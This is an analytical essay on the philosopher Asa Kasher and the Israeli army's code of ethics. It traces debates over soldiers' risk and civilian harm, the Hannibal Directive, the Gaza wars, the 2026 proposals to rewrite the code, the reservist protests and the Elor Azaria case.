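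The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Margalit and Walzer accept that a state has special duties to its citizens. They wrote that Israel could risk soldiers to rescue hostages at Entebbe without owing such a rescue to citizens of other states. Answering further letters that August, they added that the United States need not provide Afghans with health care or police protection. Kasher and Yadlin reject the "zero risk" label because soldiers fighting on the ground are always in danger. The two sides disagree about whether soldiers must take some extra risk solely to protect civilians outside the state's control, as Margalit and Walzer hold and Kasher and Yadlin deny.

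Kasher and Yadlin complain that "some risk" is too vague for an army, because each commander would set a different level. But Kasher also holds that no formula can determine how many civilian deaths a military gain is worth. If commanders can make that judgement, they can also judge how much extra danger to accept. Kasher and Yadlin are more convincing when they say that terrorists who hide among civilians bear the primary blame for the danger, but the soldiers still decide where and when to fire. A special duty to citizens explains why Israel rescues Israelis first, but not why its soldiers may protect themselves by leaving more of the danger to people who threaten no one. The soldier's question is strongest as an objection to an order to make a near-suicidal search, which Walzer does not ask for.

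Kasher and Yadlin would rather avoid the choice. When a terrorist hides among civilians in a building in the Palestinian Authority's territory, they would start breaking down the walls with an armoured tractor instead of bombing the building or sending in infantry. The aim is to make the civilians leave and the terrorist surrender. This is a good solution when the army has a tractor nearby and enough time.

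Drones appeal to Kasher for a similar reason. In *Killing from afar* (Arkin, 2016), he says they remove the danger to the pilot and give the operator a better and longer view of the target. He would like software that aborts a strike when children appear, for example when a school bus stops beside a rocket store. This is an easy case, because the army can strike the store the next day. Kasher also sees no reason to assume that people are better than computers at finding and correcting errors. He compares an armed drone to a landmine, for which the person who laid it is responsible. The comparison works less well for a system that selects its own targets, because designers, intelligence officers and commanders may share responsibility.

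### From Cast Lead to the war after October 7

Kasher applied these ideas to Operation Cast Lead, Israel's campaign in Gaza from 27 December 2008 to 18 January 2009. Ten Israeli soldiers and three Israeli civilians died, while Palestinian sources counted more than a thousand dead in Gaza. He argued that the decision to fight was self-defence after years of rocket fire. He wrote that anyone who disagreed had to name an alternative that would have protected Israelis immediately and effectively. The operation did not meet that standard, since by his own account it aimed only to improve security in the areas under fire.

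His argument about proportionality is better. Critics compared the numbers of dead on each side, but Kasher replied that the danger matters as well as the deaths. He thought a rocket that hit an empty classroom in Ashkelon on a Saturday would have killed dozens of children on a school day.

Kasher also said that nobody could judge particular acts before the army had finished its inquiries. But he dismissed the accusations of war crimes as "neither objective nor serious", though the same lack of facts should have made him cautious. In 2011 he told The Jerusalem Post that the operation had killed 200 people with no link to Hamas, the Islamist movement that rules Gaza, and that some had died because soldiers acted unprofessionally. His figure leaves out the Hamas policemen whom Israel killed at a graduation ceremony on the first day. He considered them legitimate targets because they would soon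 have joined the fighting, so his test of who is "non-dangerous" includes what people are likely to do as well as what they are doing.

After Hamas led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel went to war in Gaza. Twenty days after the attack, Kasher (2023) argued in *Israel's Laws of War*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, that some collateral damage was unavoidable when fighters were so deeply embedded in the population. He stressed that Israel had a framework for limiting it, based on human dignity in Israeli law, the international laws of war and the army's code. In November he told Connelly (2023), in *Fight to the death*, that the army would never bomb a city merely to terrify its people, and that its planning had reduced the expected harm before a pilot reached the target. These statements describe rules and procedures but do not show whether commanders followed them. Kasher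 was more critical once he had seen evidence of soldiers' behaviour.

By 2025 foreign media had sent Kasher hundreds of videos that soldiers had filmed of themselves and posted online. All Israel News' *Author of IDF's ethical code* reports that he then told Israel's Kan radio he had seen "no end" of improper acts but nothing that amounted to genocide, and that he had no basis for generalising about the army. Asked about Palestinians whom Israeli forces had killed near food distribution points, he said that warning fire did not seem to fit the army's values and called for an examination. He opposed the cabinet's decision to conquer Gaza because it did not set clear objectives for the soldiers or bring the hostages home.

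The videos are good evidence of indiscipline, but they do little to show whether there was genocide. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, which may be more evident in orders, policy and patterns of killing than in clips that soldiers choose to share. Kasher's objection to the conquest also omits a consequence of his own ranking. If Israel established effective control over Gaza, uninvolved residents there would move from the fourth group to the second, and soldiers would have to accept danger to protect them.

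Walzer supported going to war after October 7 but later turned against it. In extracts from an interview with Haaretz (2026), he said that the war became unjust once Israel could pursue its aims by political means, and he called the attempt to win by destroying Gaza "criminal". He doubted that the army still weighed civilian harm in the later bombing, citing the destruction of some forty apartments to hit an observation unit on a roof. He was less certain about what risks soldiers should take, the question he had debated with Kasher. He said that Hamas's tunnels beneath the city had created a new kind of war in which this was hard to answer.

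Walzer considered the siege the most serious moral failure. He argued that whoever causes destruction must care for its helpless victims, even if their own rulers do not. Kasher and Yadlin had written in 2016 that without effective control, Israel bears no moral responsibility for the routine of life in Gaza. That position is hard to maintain when Israel decides how much food enters. If the army blocks a district's supplies, it is at least partly responsible for the hunger that follows, even if it does not govern the district.

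In *Peace in Gaza*, Jeff McMahan (2026), another just-war theorist, rejected the argument that Israel had to keep fighting until it crushed Hamas. He replied that even if Hamas was an unsuitable partner for peace talks, Israel met the proposed conditions for successful talks less well than Hamas did.

Kasher had confidence in military inquiries and argued in 2009 that moral judgement must wait for the army's findings. In a letter made available by Verfassungsblog (2026), critics told the army's new chief lawyer in December 2025 that after two years of war the army had published nothing about how many complaints its investigators were examining, whom they suspected or how far the cases had got. If judgement must wait for the findings, the army can delay it by not publishing them.

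### The Hannibal Directive

Three senior officers drafted the Hannibal Directive in 1986, after Hezbollah tried to abduct two soldiers into Lebanon. The order was to stop the captors "even at the price of harming or wounding our soldiers". Kasher helped amend it in the 1990s. The army never published the full text, so it is hard to tell how much he changed.

In his 2009 essay, Kasher insisted that the order's aim was to bring the captive home. He said that commanders and journalists had misread it as permission to kill a soldier rather than let the enemy take him. He draws the same distinction here as for the house in Gaza, between aiming at an enemy and aiming at the person beside him. But the order told soldiers to shoot at a vehicle carrying a comrade and to do everything possible to stop it escaping, so it was easy to misread under pressure. The army revoked the order in 2016, according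 to *'Unlawful, unethical, horrifying'* (Fink, 2024), a Haaretz report.

On October 7, Hamas fighters held 14 civilians in a house in Kibbutz Be'eri. Brigadier General Barak Hiram said he had ordered a tank commander to fire on the house "even at the cost of civilian casualties", and only one of the hostages inside survived. Kasher did not want to confirm the details before an investigation, but he told Haaretz in January 2024 that firing a tank at a building to stop captors moving civilians into Gaza would be "intolerable". He said he had seen every version of the directive, and that none mentioned civilians or allowed anyone to kill an Israeli citizen. He was equally critical of reports that helicopters had fired on cars heading for the border, possibly with hostages inside.

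Be'eri closely resembles the imaginary capture of Manara, and Kasher's verdict matches what he and Yadlin wrote about that case in 2009. Be'eri also makes Margalit and Walzer's challenge more concrete, because a family trapped beside gunmen in Gaza may be as harmless and as unable to leave as the captives in Be'eri were.

The army said it would investigate after the war. Kasher, who usually defended the army's right to investigate itself first, wanted an inquiry at once, with state prosecutors taking over if necessary. That July, according to Common Dreams, Haaretz reported that the army had used the directive repeatedly on October 7. Kasher blamed a military culture that honours self-sacrifice above everything. Israelis grow up with the legend that Joseph Trumpeldor, a Zionist fighter killed in 1920, said as he died that it was good to die for one's country. Kasher wanted every soldier to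 be told that dying for one's country is bad.

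## The fight over the army's code and Kasher's part in public debate

Israeli soldiers fought in Gaza under a revised version of the code of ethics Kasher had drafted. In 2000 Elazar Stern, the army's chief education officer, set up a committee to revise the code, and the chief of staff, Shaul Mofaz, approved the new text in 2001. Critics of "Kasher's code" are therefore often criticizing wording that other people wrote.

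### The second committee

Daniel Statman, a philosopher at the University of Haifa who sat on the committee, told the Jewish podcast 18Forty that Stern thought the 1994 code was not Jewish enough and wanted it to include love of the country and the people. The philosophers on the committee also found the code too complicated. They spent about a year reducing it to a page that could hang in every army office, and they put three fundamental values at the top: defence of the state, love of the homeland, and human dignity.

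Kasher does not seem to have taken part. Neither Statman nor the reserve officers Gabi Siboni and Erez Winner, in JISS's *The IDF Needs to Return to Its Core Values*, name him among the committee's members. Blum writes in a hostile column, *Asa Kasher's unkosher disloyalty*, that the army updated the code without his input. Kasher later called the 2001 text an "adaptation" of the 1994 one. That is a mild word, since Statman says the committee considered Kasher's principle for the use of force a legitimate view but "completely wrong and problematic".

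The table compares the 1994 code with the revised code. It uses the English version of the 1994 code at Ahavat Israel. Its sources for the revised code are Jacob, in *War and terrorism in Jewish law*, The iCenter's *Approaching Conflicts* and the IDF's *Our Mission*.

| | 1994 | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | The preface makes completing the mission and winning the "compass" for balancing values | Part of the title of one value, "Perseverance in the Mission and Pursuit of Victory" |
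| Purity of arms | Force only for the mission, without unnecessary injury to soldiers or civilians | Force only for the mission and only as far as it requires, and never to harm uninvolved civilians or prisoners |
| Human dignity | One of the things soldiers must not harm unnecessarily | A fundamental value |
| Sources of the values | The traditions of the Jewish people, the state and the army | The traditions of the army, the state and the Jewish people, and universal moral values |

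Statman says that his committee replaced Kasher's distinction between necessary and unnecessary harm with one between combatants and non-combatants. He thought Kasher's rule put an impossible burden on soldiers, who cannot know whether they need to kill a particular enemy fighter. But the committee kept the ban on unnecessary harm when it added one on harming non-combatants, so a soldier who sees beaten enemy troops running away must still ask whether his mission requires him to shoot.

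Kasher has also claimed credit for adding human dignity to the code, which the later committee did. In *Killer Israeli Soldier Deserves Prison Not Pardon*, published in The Forward, he wrote that he was "very proud" of having introduced human dignity, purity of arms and human life into the code. Of these, only purity of arms and human life were among his eleven values.

### Stateliness

In 2022 the chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, added a fourth fundamental value, stateliness (*mamlachtiyut*), which means acting for the state as a whole and not for a party or sector. Under the new clause, the IDF is "the people's army", subject to the law and the government.

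In the INSS paper *Stateliness, IDF style*, Kasher and his colleague Meir Elran reviewed the change. They called it "welcome, albeit belated"; Mofaz had wanted a review every five years, and the army had taken twenty. They were less pleased with the wording, which explained stateliness by calling the IDF "a stately army". If the word meant only that the state controls the army, as it had for Israel's first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, the law already covered it.

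Kochavi had justified the value as a way to win public trust. Kasher and Elran doubted that the public would notice it. They thought it could work only if the army stayed out of politics and punished soldiers who did not, and if politicians and journalists treated the army as apolitical, which the army could not guarantee.

### The case against the code

Siboni and Winner make the fullest military argument. They consider victory an army's supreme moral value because an army exists to remove threats to its citizens. They write that Mofaz wanted victory among the core values in 2000, that the academics on the committee resisted, and that the result was an "almost apologetic" compromise. Avi Sagi, one of those academics, has since said that victory justifies force only if it meets the standard of self-defence, and that otherwise the word belongs in "basketball or chess". His critics reply that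 soldiers who learn only to complete missions may complete every mission and still leave the enemy able to attack again. The attack of October 7 gives this argument much of its force, because Israel had already fought several campaigns against Hamas without removing it.

The complaint that the code lacks Jewish content is almost as old as the code. In 1997 Hauser wrote that any democratic army could adopt the text without changing a word. According to Siboni and Winner, Kasher told officers much the same in his staff college course, and said that the code might suit even the modern German army. They add that commanders in Gaza prepared their men for battle by talking about the land, the people and their shared heritage rather than universal human dignity. If soldiers fight for these things, they will find little meaning in a code that leaves them out.

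The third charge is that the code makes soldiers hesitate. In *Institutional hesitation* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), Avi Abelow, who served for more than thirty years, argues that soldiers know a court may spend months examining a decision they made in seconds. He thinks this culture contributed to the confusion on October 7. He also says that troops in Gaza had to search buildings that were probably booby-trapped, when they could have destroyed them from a distance.

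Much of the argument about victory does not match Kasher's text. His preface made victory part of the "compass", which gave winning more authority than it has in the revised code. Siboni and Winner regret the removal of "initiative and victory", but victory is not among the ten older values they want to restore, and initiative survived in Kasher's definition of responsibility. They also describe both committees as mostly academics, although Kasher was the only academic among the four members in 1994. Their criticism of the second committee is better founded, because its text has no rule comparable to Kasher's for deciding between conflicting values. The politician Moshe Feiglin goes much further and told The Jerusalem Post that purity of arms treats the word "victory" as immoral, but neither version of that clause mentions victory.

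Hauser has a fair case that the 1994 text lacks Jewish content. It listed Jewish tradition first among its sources, but none of its eleven values refers to the Jewish people. Its drafters refused to ask for loyalty to a Jewish state because non-Jews also serve. The second committee partly answered this complaint by adding love of the homeland and a reference to Israel as "a Jewish and democratic state". It also moved Jewish tradition from first to third among the sources and added universal moral values, so critics who object to universalism are mostly objecting to the second committee's changes.

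The charge of hesitation mostly concerns orders, rules of engagement and military courts. In August 2026, for example, the army began to require higher approval for some strikes in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post reported more than 65 crossings of the ceasefire line afterwards, three times the number in the week before the change. Commanders could tighten or relax the new rule without changing the code, whether or not the rule caused the increase. A senior military official told the newspaper he was certain that soldiers did not hold their fire for legal reasons, since very few of their decisions reach investigators. But soldiers may fear an investigation even if it is unlikely. Kasher agrees with Abelow about the searches. He has long opposed sending soldiers into a building only to spare people who stayed after a warning.

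### Kasher on victory and on Jewish values

Kasher gave his view of victory in "The Ethics of Protective Edge", an essay he wrote after the 2014 war in Gaza. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, he thinks that victory still makes sense in a war between regular armies, where one side can destroy the other's ability to fight, but that total victory over terrorists who live among civilians is often obsolete or out of reach. He has also written that "victory has been replaced by the ideal of successfully accomplishing given missions".

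This is sound advice for a soldier. A company commander can clear a tunnel or hold a road, but he cannot decide whether Israel will destroy Hamas, contain it or negotiate with it. It works less well for the cabinet and the General Staff, who choose the missions and have to ask what those missions will achieve together. It is also in tension with Kasher's 1994 preface, which named victory alongside the mission without distinguishing between kinds of war.

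Rabbi Oury Cherki, who helped write one of the new drafts, holds that "there is nothing more moral than victory", and that an army on the side of good fails morally if it fights evil only for a draw. The condition that the army be on the side of good is important because an aggressor's victory has no moral value. Sagi could accept that the value of winning depends on the justice of the war. He and Cherki differ over whether an army should teach victory as a value in itself or as a means of defending the country.

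Kasher answered the complaint about Jewish content when he published *Professional Jewish Ethics*, a 756-page book he wrote with his former student Tsuriel Rashi over some fifteen years. In Ynet's *Some people think it is forbidden even to talk to those who*, he said that his codes would have gained nothing from "an artificial Jewish overlay". He argued that no other army's code includes purity of arms and human life as values, and that the IDF's does because Jewish tradition restrains force and puts saving life above almost everything.

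The answer is consistent with what he reportedly told the staff college, since any army could adopt values that only one has adopted so far. It also explains how a code can draw partly on Judaism without naming it. But it does not meet Hauser and Dayan's demand that soldiers learn from the text whose army they serve in. If the values do come from Jewish tradition, saying so in the code would hardly be artificial.

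### The proposals of 2026

In May 2026 about 30 members of the governing coalition signed a letter asking Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu for a complete rewrite of the code. Zvi Sukkot, who organised the letter, blamed the existing version on "extreme leftists" and accused Kasher of trying to damage the army. He wanted the code to state that Israeli soldiers' lives come before those of the enemy. Taken literally, this would change little, because neither version requires a soldier to put an enemy fighter's life before his own. The difficult cases involve civilians, and Kasher already puts Israeli soldiers' lives before those of uninvolved people in territory that Israel does not control.

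Torat HaMedina, a religious institute in Jerusalem, had published a full alternative that spring. In *Mashiv HaRuah le-Zahal* ("Restoring the Spirit to the IDF"), the rabbis Yair Kartman and Yaakov Yakir treat war as a religious commandment and object to the view that it is a necessary evil. Their five values are defence of the Jewish people, sovereignty in the Land of Israel, decisive victory, Jewish morality, and priority for Israeli soldiers' lives. Their code would give many religious soldiers the sense of purpose they miss in the present one. But Kartman and Yakir want soldiers to fight in the name of God and the people of Israel, and it is hard to see how the army could require that of non-Jewish soldiers.

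Cherki and Uzi Dayan, a former deputy chief of staff, propose a more limited revision. According to Israel National News' *Rabbi Cherki presents PM with new 'Spirit of the IDF' ethics code* (2026), their team worked on it for nine months before Cherki gave it to Netanyahu around the start of September. The draft would make victory the first of the ten values below the fundamental ones and keep purity of arms and human dignity. Dayan says the current code would suit the army of Nicaragua just as well, and the draft puts Jewish tradition first among its sources, as Kasher's 1994 text did. Dayan and Cherki hold that soldiers should not take extra risks when an enemy uses civilians as human shields, which is close to what Kasher and Yadlin argued.

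Dayan and Cherki also propose calling the document a "compass of values" rather than an ethical code, because conscripts have not chosen a profession. That is a reasonable response to a weakness in Kasher's theory. Their rule on orders is less satisfactory. It requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones, but it does not cover orders that are unlawful without being obviously so.

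Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister and leader of the far-right party Otzma Yehudit, announced the most drastic political plan for the code on 16 October, shortly before the general election. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Itamar Ben-Gvir unveils plan to change IDF Code of Ethics*, he would, as defence minister, replace purity of arms with "Righteousness of Arms" and make it a moral guideline to rise early and kill anyone who comes to kill you. He would delete the rule limiting force to what is necessary, the bans on harming non-combatants and prisoners, and every mention of universal moral values.

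Only one of the passages Ben-Gvir would delete, the limit on force, goes back to Kasher's text. The second committee wrote the bans and the reference to universal values. Ben-Gvir would keep the sentence that gives every person inherent worth regardless of religion or nationality, which is hard to reconcile with removing the protection of prisoners. The laws of war would still forbid soldiers to harm prisoners, but young soldiers would no longer find that rule in the army's basic statement of values.

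The military official who spoke to The Jerusalem Post in September saw no need to rewrite "purity of arms" because he thought the wording was strong enough, though he admitted that the army had work to do in applying it.

### Reservists and the government

Critics of the code often point to Kasher's politics, especially his stand in 2023, when the government tried to weaken the Supreme Court and the attorney general. Many reserve officers, including pilots, said they might stop volunteering for duty. In *Democratic Values and Military Activity*, Kasher (2023) called the plan "a recipe for a regime coup" and denied that the officers were making a political statement. He argued that the code's values of purity of arms and human life rest on human dignity, and that respect for human dignity distinguishes a democracy. In his view, large parts of the code would lose their validity under a dictatorship,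 so an officer who asks whether Israel will remain democratic is asking a professional question.

In a longer paper, *Suspending Voluntary Reserve Service*, Kasher (2023) compares the officers to someone who volunteers at a community centre and finds that it is a cover for drug dealing. The volunteer did not sign up for drug dealing, so his commitment lapses. Kasher distinguishes suspending voluntary service from refusing orders, because a soldier refuses while on duty, but a volunteer who stays at home acts as a civilian.

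He then weighs the dangers, including what he calls "Hawara orders", after the finance minister's call to wipe out the Palestinian village of Hawara following a deadly attack. A commander might warn the residents and then have his men destroy a row of houses as a deterrent. This would be illegal collective punishment, but some soldiers might not recognise the order as manifestly illegal, and therefore one they must refuse. Weaker Israeli courts could also expose soldiers to the International Criminal Court, which leaves cases to states that examine their own conduct properly. Finally, a volunteer might end up serving a regime whose values he rejects.

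Kasher weighs this against the loss of readiness, of trust within the unit and of rare skills. He relies on Yadlin, with whom he wrote about terrorism, for his claim that the loss of readiness would be small and reversible. He leaves the decision to each volunteer, but says that a volunteer with special expertise should consult his commander.

The distinction between refusing an order and ceasing to volunteer is persuasive. Kasher's claim that the protest was not political is weaker. He argues that stateliness applies to routine disputes but not to threats to the regime's character, yet Israelis disagreed about whether the plan was such a threat. He also writes that the army's ethics would change fundamentally if Israel ceased to be the nation-state of the Jewish people. By that reasoning, right-wing reservists could stop volunteering under a government they believed was ending Israel's Jewish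 character. Kasher added in a note that all the reservists he had discussed reported for duty when the war began.

During the war Kasher told a protest rally that soldiers were falling "in vain" because of Netanyahu's political aims. When Ynet asked him, he refused to retract this or his description of settlers as "the murky ring within the soup". He argued that Israel should end the war and release prisoners because the hostages were in immediate danger, while the risks of doing so were smaller and more distant. Blum quotes harsher language from the same rally, where Kasher called the government "morally filthy" and said that voters had to "disinfect" it.

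Kasher says he knows how to separate political opinions from ethics. His work on the 1994 code supports that claim, since the code required soldiers to stay out of political disputes and the General Staff adopted it. His 2023 articles separate the two less well, because in them he used the code to justify a protest against the government.

Kasher's opponents exaggerate too. In *Bereaved father calls for changes to IDF's code of ethics* (Cohen, 2026), Rabbi Boaz Malet of Torat HaMedina says that the code's author supports refusal to serve and has extreme views on Israel's right to exist and to wage war. The first claim has a basis. Hauser quotes a pamphlet for Yesh Gvul, a group that supports conscientious refusal, in which Kasher called the Lebanon War "an extreme example" of a case that justified refusal. But he describes Israel as the democratic nation-state of the Jewish people, and he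 defended its decision to fight in Gaza in 2008.

### Elor Azaria

On 24 March 2016, two Palestinians attacked soldiers with knives in Hebron. Troops shot both, killing one. Eleven minutes after the attack, Sergeant Elor Azaria, a medic, shot the survivor, Abdel Fattah al-Sharif, in the head as he lay wounded on the road. A military court convicted Azaria of manslaughter and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

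Kasher objected at once to the mood around the case. In an April 2016 extract in The Jewish Independent (2016), he rejected as "wrong and pernicious" the idea that attackers should know they will not come out alive. In his Forward article the next year, he argued that the saying Ben-Gvir now wants in the code, "If someone comes to kill you, kill him first", applies only when a person has no other way to save himself. If a released prisoner threatens the prosecutor who convicted him, for example, the prosecutor should call the police and is not allowed to shoot him. Al-Sharif was no longer a threat, so the saying could not excuse Azaria.

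The argument is sound, though Kasher was careless with the facts. He wrote that the saying does not appear in the Talmud, but it does. He also described Azaria as one of the soldiers under attack at the checkpoint, but Azaria arrived later, which makes self-defence even harder to claim.

Kasher opposed a pardon because he thought public sympathy should not override the judgement of judges and commanders. He called the sentence "too light" in The Times of Israel's *As Azaria case roils politicians, IDF ethicist slams soft sentence* (2017), noting that the law allowed up to 20 years and that a medic should have treated the wounded man. Abelow thinks the trial taught soldiers that the army would turn on them if they acted. He points out that Azaria said he feared an explosive belt and the soldier who had been stabbed testified to the same fear. The court rejected this explanation.

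Azaria served nine months. President Reuven Rivlin refused to pardon him, but Rivlin's successor, Isaac Herzog, cleared Azaria's criminal record on 19 September 2026. The army had opposed a pardon, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### After the October election

The campaign against the code continued after the election, but the army has not rewritten the code. On 23 November Torat HaMedina launched a second edition of its book in memory of Malet's son, an officer who died in combat in July. Malet complained that the code places the army under "the authorities" rather than the government, but the clause that Kochavi added in 2022 already makes the army subject to the government.

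Yehoshua Shani, whose son Captain Uri Shani was killed in the war, addressed Kasher directly on 6 December at a conference in the southern town of Sderot. Channel 7's Russian-language site reports that he blamed Kasher and his partners in shaping the army's identity for "the blood of our children". Shani said he spoke after sober analysis, not in momentary anger, and that the code had changed how soldiers understood their task. The report does not connect any particular death to a clause in the code. To support his charge, Shani would have to show that an order followed from the code, that the order led to deaths, and that Kasher was responsible for the relevant words.

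In the same speech, Shani warned that a former chief of staff who had lost a son was about to form a government with Arab parties. He evidently meant Gadi Eisenkot, the leader of the Yashar party. In February 2016, a month before the shooting in Hebron, Eisenkot told school pupils that he did not want a soldier to empty his magazine at a girl holding scissors. He said the army did not operate by slogans about killing first. If Eisenkot becomes prime minister, Ben-Gvir's version of the code is unlikely to reach the troops.
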